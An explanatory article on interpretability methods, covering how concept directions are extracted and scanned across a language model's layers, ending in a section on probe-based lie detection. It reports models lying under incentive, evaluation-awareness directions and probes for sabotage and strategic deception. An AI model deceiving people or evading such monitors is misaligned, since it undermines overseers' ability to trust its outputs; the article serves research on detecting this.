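# Locating concepts and self-correction across the layers of a language model as it generates text

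## Layers, activations and directions in a model that is generating text

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by repeatedly predicting its next small piece. Between input and prediction, the network computes thousands of long lists of numbers, called internal activations. A layer scan compares every activation with a direction that represents a concept, such as honesty, or a process, such as correcting a mistake. The scores go into a table with one row for each layer of the network and one column for each piece of text. Researchers use these tables to look for signs of what a model computes but does not write. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

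### From text to activations

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer text. A chatbot produces everything it writes this way, including any remarks about its own mistakes.

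Inside the model each token position has its own vector. It starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up for that token, and then passes through a stack of layers. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. After layer $\ell$, the vector at a given position is therefore

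$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding, $a_k$ is what attention in layer $k$ added and $m_k$ is what the MLP in layer $k$ added. This running sum is the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token position is an activation, and a 200-token answer from the largest GPT-2 yields 9,600 of them.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself; layers "read" from it by a linear projection and "write" to it by addition. What a layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it, and the paper reports hints that some components do this. A high score at layer 30 may therefore reflect something that layer 12 wrote and no later layer has cancelled. The paper also points out that rotating the whole space, together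 with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour. The individual coordinates of an activation therefore have no special status, which is one reason people look for concepts as directions in the residual stream.

Attention in these models works only backwards, so an activation depends on the token at its own position and those before it, not on later ones. This helps when reading a scan, because a score just after the word "Wait" may simply reflect that word, but a score just before it cannot.

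### Concepts as directions

The idea that a concept might be a direction owes much to word vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so male and female differ along roughly the same direction in both pairs. The linear representation hypothesis applies this idea to activations. In the version that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a concept corresponds to a direction $v$ with two properties. Adding $v$ to an activation pushes the model's output towards the concept, and the dot product $v^\top h$ measures, approximately, how strongly the concept is present in $h$. A layer scan relies on the second property. A common way to find $v$ is to subtract the average activation of one group of texts from that of another.

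If every concept had its own direction $\phi_i$, an activation would be a weighted sum, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$. Take all the directions to have length 1, and let $v$ be one of them. The score is then

$$v^\top h \approx \alpha_v + \sum_{i \neq v} \alpha_i \,(v^\top \phi_i).$$

We want only the first term. The others would be zero if all the directions were at right angles, but a space of 1,600 dimensions has room for only 1,600 such directions, and many researchers suspect that models represent far more concepts than that (the superposition hypothesis). The directions can then be only nearly perpendicular, and every other active concept shifts the score slightly. A score above zero therefore need not mean that the concept is present, even if the hypothesis holds perfectly.

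*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent all features as linear directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features that way. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Researchers have found that models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in an addition problem along a spiral. The weak version survives these counterexamples, but it rules out almost nothing, because any feature that isn't linear can be treated as an exception.

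A probe can miss information in a model if researchers define the concept in the wrong terms. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations of a model that had learned from records of games of Othello, a board game. Probes for black against white stones were 62 to 75 per cent accurate, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99 per cent in the fourth of seven layers. The model did represent the board linearly, but by whose stones they were rather than by colour, which the researchers had tried first. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a linear representation has a definite meaning only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. They add that researchers must also state whether the model uses the information, since a classifier can establish only that the activation contains it.

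In a layer scan, the hypothesis is a working assumption to check for each concept. Applying one direction to a long text also assumes that the direction means the same thing throughout. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction for factuality that reversed on some questions within a few turns.

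### From the last activation to a word

At the final layer the model converts an activation into probabilities. It normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a list of raw scores, the logits, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to one:

$$z = W_U \,\mathrm{norm}(h_L), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

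Each logit is a projection score, the dot product of the normalised activation and one row of $W_U$. That row is a direction that stands for "say this token next".

In 2020, the blogger nostalgebraist applied the same step to earlier layers in *interpreting GPT* and called the method the logit lens. It shows which token the model would favour if the remaining layers did nothing. When the largest GPT-2 was given "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" (as in "autoreceptor") at some intermediate layers, before later layers settled on the correct "oregressive". The final answer was often among the top candidates by the middle of the network, but in other cases it emerged very late. When a text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the model ranked the second "plasma" first only in its last few layers, although the word had already appeared a few tokens earlier.

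The logit lens assumes that early layers use the same coordinates as the last one, which is often false. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, and proposed learning a correction for each layer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic instead used a Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change to an activation would alter the model's output at that point or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. It recovers readable content at depths where the logit lens fails, but in roughly the first third of the network it, like the logit lens, gives mostly noise.

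*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of models that run the same layers repeatedly, notes that a high readout score shows that the activation lines up with a token under the model's own output step, but not that later computation uses the information. Later layers may also overwrite the leading token before it reaches the output.

One can also apply the lens to a direction instead of an activation. If we ignore normalisation, adding $\alpha v$ to the final activation changes the logits by $\alpha W_U v$, so the largest entries of $W_U v$ correspond to the words that the direction promotes most. This gives a quick first check on any direction labelled "correction". If the top words are "Wait", "Actually" and "Sorry", the direction may do little more than make those words more likely. A list of unrelated tokens is less informative, because a direction taken from an early layer may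 influence the output only after later layers have transformed it.

### Four meanings of a correction representation

Suppose each number is a single token and a model writes, "Six boxes of 17 pens make 92. Wait, 6 × 17 is 102." The activation at each token produces the prediction for the next one, so the model predicts "92" at "make" and "Wait" at the period after "92".

| Token just read | Token written next | What the activation could carry |
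|---|---|---|
| make | 92 | The slip itself: the last layers favour a wrong number |
| 92 | . | The wrongness of the answer, which is now part of the input; perhaps a sign that the model has registered it |
| . | Wait | A state that leads to a revision; in the last layers, "Wait" as the leading candidate |
| Wait | , | The wording of a revision already under way |
| is | 102 | The replacement answer |

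People use the phrase "correction representation" for at least four of the things in this table.

*Correctness* is a relation between the text and arithmetic, so the answer 92 is wrong whether or not anything in the model responds to the error. An activation can still carry information that correlates with being wrong, and a direction can capture it. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) studies directions found by contrasting working programs with faulty ones. In the earlier experiments it builds on, the best such directions identified the right program out of four in 41 to 63 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The model in these experiments only reads finished code and does not revise it.

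*Registering an error* requires more. The activations at "92" or at the full stop have to differ because 92 conflicts with 6 × 17, not because, say, sums with two-digit numbers tend to go wrong. The difference also has to be available to later layers. Gurnee and colleagues report some of the most suggestive examples, which they found with the Jacobian lens. In one, the lens showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 detecting a bug in code it had been asked to read. In another, they told a model not to think of something, and when the forbidden thought appeared in the model's activations anyway, the lens returned the word "damn". An error signal of this kind can appear and disappear without showing in the output.

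A model can be about to revise at the full stop, before it has generated any word of the revision. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a direction that causes backtracking, meaning unprompted revision or rechecking, when they add it to the activations of a model trained for step-by-step reasoning. Properties of individual tokens did not trivially explain the effect. They derived the direction from the activations of the base model, the version from before that training, but adding it to the base model produced no backtracking. A model that is about to revise has not necessarily made an error, since it might habitually recheck every product it computes, including the correct ones.

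*Writing the words of a revision* is the most visible of the four and the easiest to mistake for the other three. It appears in the last layers at the full stop, where "Wait" becomes the most likely next token, and continues through the tokens that follow. But a model can write "Wait, let me check that" and then confirm its first answer, and "Wait" can also be part of an ordinary instruction, such as "Wait ten minutes" in a recipe.

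Some experimental models reason in vectors and write only the final answer, and they too can revise an answer before writing it. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) counts a reversal when one answer leads for at least three consecutive steps, another later leads for at least three, and the second is the final answer. The basic version of the model reversed on 32 per cent of the questions. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option that most resembled the question, which suggests that the reversals were not random. Only 52 per cent of the reversals ended at the correct answer, so even a real change of answer is often not a correction.

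Revision on request is different again, because the user decides that the model should revise. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked models to make their earlier completions less toxic in some runs, and more toxic or more concise in others. In the last two cases, the model rewrites text that had no error to correct.

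In the pens example, suppose someone scans the text with a "correction" direction and finds the highest score at layer 20, at the full stop before "Wait". All four meanings fit, because the wrong answer is in the context, the model may have registered it, a revision is coming and its first word comes next. The score alone cannot distinguish between them. A high score at one layer and one token may mean that the model is engaging the concept there, or only that the activation resembles activations from the texts used to build the direction. It may not be evidence of where the concept is at work until someone changes the activation and sees what happens to the output.

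## How a direction is extracted and scanned across layers and tokens

Scanning the pens answer for correction first requires a direction that represents correction. The usual way to find one is to run the model on two groups of texts that differ in the concept, record the activations at every layer, and work out how they differ between the groups. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known version of this procedure, Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), in *Representation Engineering* and likened it to brain imaging. Every step involves a choice, and some of these choices can change which layer has the highest score in the table.

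### Choosing a contrast set

A contrast set contains texts that express a concept and texts that do not but are otherwise as similar as possible. The set can be small. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) needed only 16 pairs of prompts to extract a direction that separates tests from ordinary use. One prompt in each pair tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator.

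LAT has separate templates for concepts and functions. A concept here is a property the model can judge, such as the happiness of a scenario or the truthfulness of an answer. A function is something the model does, such as lying or following an instruction. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a survey of the field by Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), describes concepts as static properties of a model and functions as dynamic ones.

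The concept template prompts the model to assess a concept in a text. For happiness, it starts with "Consider the happiness in the following scenario", followed by the scenario and the unfinished sentence "The happiness of the scenario is". The model has to predict a word that describes the happiness, so its activation should represent a judgement of how happy the scenario is. Zou and colleagues fill the template with many scenarios and compare the resulting activations. The scenarios must vary in happiness but don't need labels.

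The function template presents the same reply under opposite instructions. For honesty, the user's message tells the model to pretend to be an honest person in one version and a dishonest person in the other. The researchers supply the reply, which is the same true statement both times. They cut it off after its first token, after its second and so on, and each time record the activation at the last token. Let $h_\ell^{+}(i,k)$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $k$ of reply $i$ under the honest instruction, and $h_\ell^{-}(i,k)$ the activation under the dishonest one. The direction then comes from the differences

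$$d_\ell(i,k) = h_\ell^{+}(i,k) - h_\ell^{-}(i,k).$$

Both activations come from the same token after the same words of the reply, so the subtraction cancels much of the token's own effect. It does not cancel the other effects of the instruction, including the mere presence of the word "dishonest" in the context.

Correction would fit either template. With the concept template, one would ask the model how much correction a passage contains. The direction would then reflect how the model judges a revision it reads, which may not resemble its state just before it revises its own answer. With the function template, one would tell the model to correct its mistakes in one version and to leave them alone in the other. That direction would partly reflect obedience to the instruction, although the most interesting corrections are the ones a model makes without being asked.

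An instruction does not guarantee the behaviour either, so researchers who let the model write its own replies often check them. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), a study of altruism and other traits in game-playing models, used a second model to rate every reply from 0 to 100 for the trait. It kept a pair only if the reply meant to show the trait scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50. A contrast set for correction would need a similar filter to remove cases in which the model was supposed to revise its answer but did not.

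### Choosing the tokens to read

By default, LAT reads a concept at the last token of the template, just before the model would answer, but it can also read at the word that names the concept. Zou and colleagues compared these positions on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with and without a misleading hint from the user. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat, the hint reduced accuracy from 49.7 to 37.8 per cent at the last token, but only from 56.8 to 56.2 per cent at the token "truth". This may be because the last activation reflects whatever is about to influence the next word, including the hint.

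The last word of a sentence can also be a poor place to read activations. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which looks for a truth direction using true and false statements, takes activations from the punctuation mark that ends each statement. When the researchers used the last word instead, the activations sometimes differed mainly because of the word itself. Statements ending in "China", for example, formed a cluster whether they were true or false.

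Many studies average over a whole response. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, do this to find a direction for how closely a model keeps to its default assistant character. *Many Are My Names* (2026), another study of the characters that models adopt, explains that averaging isolates an effect that runs through the whole generation. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extract directions for emotions from short stories, and start the average at the fiftieth token because the emotion should be apparent by then.

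An average assumes that the concept is present through most of the text. This is reasonable for a character or a mood, but less so for a correction. In the pens example the moment of interest is the full stop before "Wait". If that token scored 10 in a 200-token answer and all the others scored 0, the average would be 0.05. The arithmetic is the same whether one averages the activations first or the scores first, because for a fixed direction

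$$v^\top\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\Big) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} v^\top h_t.$$

Averaging the scores in one row of a layer scan therefore gives exactly the score of the averaged activation. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) also tries the maximum, the last token and a weighted sum. A maximum would preserve a brief peak, but it would also preserve a single outlier, and longer texts are more likely to contain one.

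The choice of tokens to read can change which layers appear to carry a concept. Heidari and colleagues tested how well their direction separated evaluation prompts from ordinary ones in Nemotron, a 49-billion-parameter model. At the last token, the earliest layers reached an AUROC of about 0.8, meaning that a random prompt from one group outscored a random prompt from the other about 80 per cent of the time. Later layers stayed near 0.5, the level of chance. When the researchers averaged over the tokens of the prompt, the middle layers separated the groups too. A plot of the last token alone could therefore wrongly suggest that the distinction disappears after a few layers.

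In other cases, the score at one token is a good predictor of the scores that follow. Sofroniew and colleagues measured emotion scores in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. Across eight prompts, these scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average over the first 20 tokens of the reply. The correlation was only 0.59 for scores at the punctuation ending the user's message.

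### Collecting activations at every layer

A researcher can scan an existing text without generating it again by feeding the prompt and the finished answer through the model in a single pass, a technique known as teacher forcing. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations are the same as when the model first generated the text, apart from rounding. Researchers commonly save the residual stream after each layer's MLP. For a 200-token answer from the largest GPT-2, the saved activations take up about 31 megabytes at two bytes per number.

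Layer numbering can cause mistakes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) documents that, for Qwen2 and Llama models with $L$ layers, the widely used HuggingFace software returns $L+1$ sets of activations, numbered from 0. Set 0 is the embedding, before any layer has run. Only the last set has passed through the model's final normalisation, so if all the sets are plotted together, a sudden change at the last layer may come from that normalisation and not from anything the layer computed.

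### Fitting the direction

The simplest direction is the difference in means:

$$v_\ell = \mu_\ell^{+} - \mu_\ell^{-}, \qquad \hat v_\ell = \frac{v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell\rVert}.$$

$\mu_\ell^{+}$ is the mean activation at layer $\ell$ for texts with the concept, $\mu_\ell^{-}$ is the mean for texts without it, and $\hat v_\ell$ is $v_\ell$ scaled to unit length. If the texts come in pairs, $v_\ell$ is also the average of the paired differences. The method assumes that the two groups differ on average only in the concept. If the positive texts are also longer or more formal, the direction will include text length or formality too.

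Some concepts have no obvious opposite. Sofroniew and colleagues worked with 171 emotions, so for each one they subtracted the mean over all the emotions. They then removed directions along which emotionally neutral texts vary. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), which applies the method to two smaller open models, writes this step as

$$v_e = u_e - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (u_e \cdot p_k)\, p_k,$$

where $u_e$ is the uncleaned vector for emotion $e$ and the $p_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the variation among neutral texts. This assumes that whatever varies most in neutral text is irrelevant to the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the step removed some of the fluctuation from token to token, but that their qualitative findings held without it.

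LAT usually takes the first principal component of paired differences instead. Let $d_i$ be the normalised difference between the two activations in pair $i$ at a given layer, and $\bar d$ the mean of these differences. The first principal component is the unit vector along which they vary most:

$$v_\ell = \arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert = 1} \sum_i \big(u^\top (d_i - \bar d)\big)^2.$$

When every difference runs from dishonest to honest, subtracting the mean $\bar d$ removes the direction one wants to find. For functions, LAT therefore reverses the sign of every second difference, so that the mean is near zero and honesty appears as variation around it. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, since $v$ and $-v$ fit equally well, so Zou and colleagues use labels to decide which end means "more". They typically fit the component on 5 to 128 pairs.

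Principal component analysis can find a concept's direction in unlabelled pairs, but it relies on the concept causing more variation than anything else. If, in randomly ordered pairs, the concept shifts activations by 1 along one axis and text length shifts them by 3 along another, the first principal component will follow text length. Zou and colleagues report that a small fraction of their runs did much worse than average because a random sample of texts contained a superficial feature that the component picked up. Lu and colleagues compared the first principal component with the difference in means and found a cosine similarity above 0.60 at every layer of three models. They still recommend the difference in means, because the first component in another model may represent something other than the concept.

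A linear probe learns its direction by trying to classify the texts. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which uses probes to detect sabotage by models, gives the score of text $x$ at layer $\ell$ as

$$s_\ell(x) = \frac{w_\ell^\top h_\ell(x)}{\kappa_\ell} + b_\ell,$$

where $\kappa_\ell$ is the typical length of an activation at that layer. Training chooses the weights $w_\ell$ and the offset $b_\ell$ that make the average loss over the training texts as small as possible. For a text with score $s$, the loss is

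$$L_{\text{positive}} = \ln(1+e^{-s}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad L_{\text{negative}} = \ln(1+e^{s}),$$

depending on the class of the text. The loss is small when the score has the right sign and is far from zero. The weights $w_\ell$ then serve as the direction.

The best direction for classifying texts may not be the one along which the model represents the concept, and *The Geometry of Truth* explains why. Suppose that truth moves activations along $(1,0)$, while an unrelated feature moves them back and forth along $(1,1)$. The unrelated feature then disturbs any score taken along $(1,0)$. A classifier can cancel most of this disturbance by subtracting the second coordinate, which tilts its direction away from truth. With a little noise added, so that the covariance matrix has 1.1 on the diagonal and 1 off it, the best classifying direction is proportional to $(1.1,-1)$, which is 42 degrees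 away from truth. In general, the best direction is $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^{+}-\mu^{-})$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the classes. Logistic regression, the method behind the loss above, finds the same direction if the data are unlimited and both classes have the same covariance.

Experiments that add the directions to activations give this explanation some support. *The Geometry of Truth* used directions fitted to statements about cities to try to make LLaMA-2-13B treat false statements as true and true ones as false. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 a complete reversal, the difference in means scored 0.77 and 0.90, while logistic regression scored only 0.13 and 0.19. But in the 70-billion-parameter model, logistic regression did about as well. Zou and colleagues report a similar contrast for a direction meant to track how pleasant a scenario is, where logistic regression classified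 best but hardly changed the model's behaviour. A logistic regression probe is therefore a sensible choice for a detector, but the difference in means is safer for a scan meant to find what affects the model's behaviour.

### A direction for each layer, or one for all

LAT fits a direction at every layer and projects each layer's activations onto that layer's own direction. The alternative is to choose one direction, often from the layer where it separates the classes best, and apply it at every layer. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) describes the usual reliance on one best layer as taking a snapshot of a longer process.

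Each layer should have its own direction because a concept's direction can change a great deal between layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) fitted difference-in-means directions for 17 concepts in 29 models. Within the stretch of layers around a concept's peak separation, the directions at the first and last layers had an average cosine similarity of only 0.285, whereas estimation noise alone would have left it near 0.970. Suppose the class means at the last layer are 10 apart. Projecting them onto an earlier layer's direction that has a cosine of 0.285 with the line between them gives a gap of only 2.85, so the concept would seem to fade because the scan used the wrong direction.

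But one fixed direction has an advantage that follows from the running sum in the residual stream. The change in its raw score from one layer to the next is exactly what that layer wrote along the direction:

$$\hat v^\top h_\ell - \hat v^\top h_{\ell-1} = \hat v^\top (a_\ell + m_\ell).$$

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) uses such a scan to trace how a model labels a sentence after seeing a few examples. The score along one fixed direction, measured at the token just before the label, rises from 2.5 after layer 18 to 12.3 after layer 23, so layers 19 to 23 together must have added 9.8 along that direction. The score falls again in later layers, which must have written in the opposite direction. If each layer has its own direction, the change in score also includes $(\hat v_\ell - \hat v_{\ell-1})^\top h_{\ell-1}$, which comes from the change in direction from one layer to the next.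 The score can then rise at a layer that adds nothing along its own direction.

Extracting a separate direction at each layer is suited to measuring how well that layer distinguishes the classes, if the contrast set isolates the same concept at every layer. To find which layers write a particular signal, it is more suitable to use one fixed direction across layers, if the signal keeps that direction through the network.

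### Projecting new text

Scanning a new answer means taking the dot product of each activation with the direction for its layer. Zou and colleagues used their honesty directions to scan the first 40 tokens of replies from Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, a chat model. They used one vector per layer at all 40 positions. They could do this because the function template supplies activations from every token of a reply, on the reasoning that the model has to engage with honesty each time it generates a token. Reusing the vector also measures all the tokens at a given layer along the same axis, which assumes that the layer represents honesty the same way at every position.

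Scanning across tokens is less justified for a direction from the concept template. The direction comes from a single position, where the model is about to answer a question about the text, and an ordinary answer contains no such position. One can still compute the score at every token, but a low value may mean only that the model is not making the judgement at that token.

### Putting layers on the same scale

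Raw scores are poorly suited to comparing layers, although a layer scan usually appears as a heat map with one colour scale, which invites that comparison. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) explains that in the most common language model design, layers add their outputs to the residual stream without normalising them, so activations grow longer with depth. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) concludes that activations from different layers do not share a scale, and divides out their length before comparing them.

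An invented example with two layers and two-dimensional activations shows the consequences. At layer A, the mean activation is $(2,1)$ for positive texts and $(0,1)$ for negative ones, and each class has a standard deviation of 0.5 along the line between the means. At layer B, the means are $(12,10)$ and $(4,10)$, and the standard deviation is 8. The unit direction $\hat v$ is $(1,0)$ at both layers. The common scores for a token whose activation equals the positive mean at each layer are as follows, where $m$ is the midpoint between the class means and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation.

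| Score | Formula | Layer A | Layer B | Assumption when comparing layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | $\hat v^\top h$ | 2 | 12 | Zero and the unit of length mean the same at every layer |
| Centred | $\hat v^\top (h-m)$ | 1 | 4 | The unit of length means the same at every layer |
| Cosine | $\hat v^\top h / \lVert h\rVert$ | 0.89 | 0.77 | Only the orientation of an activation matters |
| Standardised | $\hat v^\top (h-m)/\sigma$ | 2 | 0.5 | New texts vary as much as the texts that supplied $\sigma$ |

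Raw and centred scores peak at layer B, while cosine and standardised scores peak at layer A, although the activations are the same in every row of the table.

The raw score is the hardest to defend here, because a token at the *negative* mean of layer B would score 4, twice as much as the positive token at layer A. Centring removes this problem by making zero the halfway point between the classes. *The Geometry of Truth* instead subtracts the mean of each dataset, and *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) subtracts the mean over all the characters that its models play. A centred score of 1 then means that the token is above average for that collection, so the score depends on what else is in the collection.

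Centring still favours layer B, because its gap of 8 is larger than layer A's gap of 2. Standardising accounts for how much the classes overlap. If scores in each class follow a normal distribution, about one negative text in six would score at least as high as our token at layer B, but only about 3 in 100,000 would at layer A. The corresponding AUROCs are 0.76 for layer B and 0.998 for layer A, so layer A is clearly better for deciding whether a token belongs with the positive texts. The weakness of standardising is that a small contrast set gives a poor estimate of $\sigma$. The estimate should also come from texts that weren't used to fit the direction, because with thousands of dimensions and a few dozen texts, the classes will look better separated than they are.

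Henry uses a related measure to compare whole layers rather than single tokens:

$$S(\ell) = \frac{\lVert \mu_\ell^{+} - \mu_\ell^{-}\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\big(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_\ell^{+} + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_\ell^{-}\big)}}.$$

The denominator includes the spread in all directions, not only along $\hat v$, so a layer can get a low value because its activations vary in ways unrelated to the concept.

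The argument for cosine, which ignores length, is that an activation's length seems to carry little information about concepts. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), probes trained on activations scaled to length 1 were almost as accurate as probes trained on raw ones, and probes given only the length were close to chance. In the common design, each layer also normalises its input before using it, so doubling the whole activation barely changes what the layer computes.

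But cosine also depends on parts of the activation that are unrelated to the concept. At layer B, both class means have a second coordinate of 10. This shared coordinate doesn't separate the classes, but it lengthens the activation and lowers the cosine. The term "cosine score" can also refer to different calculations. If we first subtract the midpoint between the class means, our token's cosine is exactly 1 at both layers. Tyagi and Heimersheim instead take the cosine with the positive mean minus the cosine with the negative mean, which gives 0.55 at layer A and 0.12 at layer B.

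These choices matter much less when comparing tokens within a layer. Centring and standardising apply the same constants to every token at a layer, so they change neither the order of the tokens nor the layer's AUROC. Cosine can change the order because it divides each token's score by the length of its activation. The effect can be large at the start of a prompt, where *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* found that some early positions have activation lengths very different from those of later ones. Centring and standardising therefore don't change which token scores highest at layer 20, but either can change which layer scores highest.

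### Combining layers

Tyagi and Heimersheim note that nobody knows the best layer for a concept in advance. One response is to combine several layers. Zou and colleagues built a lie detector by summing dishonesty scores over the middle 20 layers, where their directions performed best. *Telling FIBS* fits separate probes at six depths, from 30 to 90 per cent of the way through the model, and uses them as an ensemble. Combining layers helps if they carry the same concept but the errors differ between layers, because the errors then partly cancel.

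When scores are added across layers, the choice of scale determines how much each layer counts. In the two-layer example, layer B supplies 12 of the raw total of 14, while layer A supplies 2 of the standardised total of 2.5. Adding the scores also hides which layers produced them, which is what a layer scan is meant to show. If middle layers register the mistake in the pens answer and the last layers make the word "Wait" more likely, the total at the full stop will be high, but either effect alone could produce the same total if it were strong enough.

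## The case that a scan shows the model engaging a concept

Some researchers who scan models read a high score as a sign that the model is engaging the concept at that layer and token. If the honesty score falls while a model writes a sentence, they infer that something dishonest is going on inside it, whether or not the words show it. They support this with an argument about the right level for studying a network, and with experiments in which directions derived from simple texts detected lies in very different ones.

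### Populations instead of single neurons

Zou and colleagues take their argument from neuroscience. In 2021 Barack and Krakauer described two views of how brains produce thought. The Sherringtonian view explains cognition by the connections between individual neurons, while the Hopfieldian view explains it by patterns of activity across populations of neurons. Zou and colleagues argue that researchers using the Sherringtonian approach have explained simple mechanisms but struggled to explain complex ones, and that the same will hold for language models. Honesty would then be a pattern across thousands of numbers, and a direction in activation space is a natural way to read such a pattern.

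Two features of language models fit this view. First, no coordinate of an activation is special, so a single coordinate is an unpromising place to look for honesty. Second, networks often keep working after researchers remove an entire layer. A circuit with backup components would also keep working, so Zou and colleagues go too far when they consider this incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. But researchers can still read a signal without knowing which components produced it.

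None of this shows that a particular direction tracks the concept it is labelled with. A direction labelled "honesty" might track some other pattern that usually accompanies honesty. The case therefore depends mostly on whether the direction generalises. If a direction found using one kind of text also works on texts that have little in common with it except honesty, honesty is the most likely explanation.

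### The honesty experiments of 2023

Zou and colleagues distinguish honesty from truthfulness. A truthful model avoids false statements, while an honest model states what it believes, even if that belief is wrong. A lie detector should therefore respond when a statement conflicts with the model's belief, not whenever the statement is false.

Their honesty directions, which came from true statements paired with instructions to be honest or dishonest, classified held-out examples of the same kind with over 90 per cent accuracy. This is weak evidence, because every example contained one of the two instructions, and a direction that only detected the instruction would have done as well.

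They then scanned replies to prompts that gave the model an incentive to lie but no instruction about honesty. Vicuna-33B-Uncensored admitted to copying homework in one reply and denied having killed someone in another. The scan of the denial showed clearly more dishonesty over the first 40 tokens. The direction had carried over to a new format, but with only two replies, the difference could also come from their different subjects.

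The lie detector scores each token by summing the negated honesty scores over the middle 20 layers. In one test, the model played a student with a D- who had thrown away the teacher's gradebook and had to report the grade. It first answered that it would admit to the D-. When the user asked what it would do if it had to avoid a bad grade, it claimed a B+, and the detector responded more strongly. When it wrote the honest grade, the model had given D a probability of 39.8 per cent, C 37.3, B 11.6 and A 11.3, so it had come close to giving a false answer. Zou and colleagues suggest that the output may hide a tendency to lie that the activations reveal. The example is a weaker test of detection because the model went on to write that the B+ was a lie.

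The detector also responded to hallucinations, in which a model makes up facts. The researchers define a hallucination as dishonest only if the model has some sense that the answer is false.

Zou and colleagues ran a larger test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The usual scoring method takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. They also asked the model to rate how truthful each answer was, and separately chose the answer that scored highest along a truthfulness direction. They extracted the direction from three sets of examples, so the last column gives a range.

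| LLaMA-2-Chat model | Likeliest answer (% correct) | Model's own rating (% correct) | Truthfulness direction (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0–58.9 |
| 13 billion | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6–54.2 |
| 70 billion | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9–69.8 |

The three sets gave similar results even though one had only a handful of examples, so overfitting is an unlikely explanation. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models have a consistent internal concept of truth and often knowingly give answers that depart from it. The evidence for the internal concept is stronger than the evidence that the models knowingly give wrong answers. A model can rank a common misconception first simply because people often write it, without lying. In the 13-billion-parameter model, asking for a rating also worked almost as well as reading the activations.

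### Lies that nobody told the model to tell

The 2023 researchers gave only a few examples of lying and left a full evaluation to others. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) carried one out on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They reused the honest and dishonest instructions with true statements, so the training data contained no lies, but they trained a logistic regression probe at layer 22 of 80. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that, at every token used for training, the model could still have finished the sentence truthfully or falsely.

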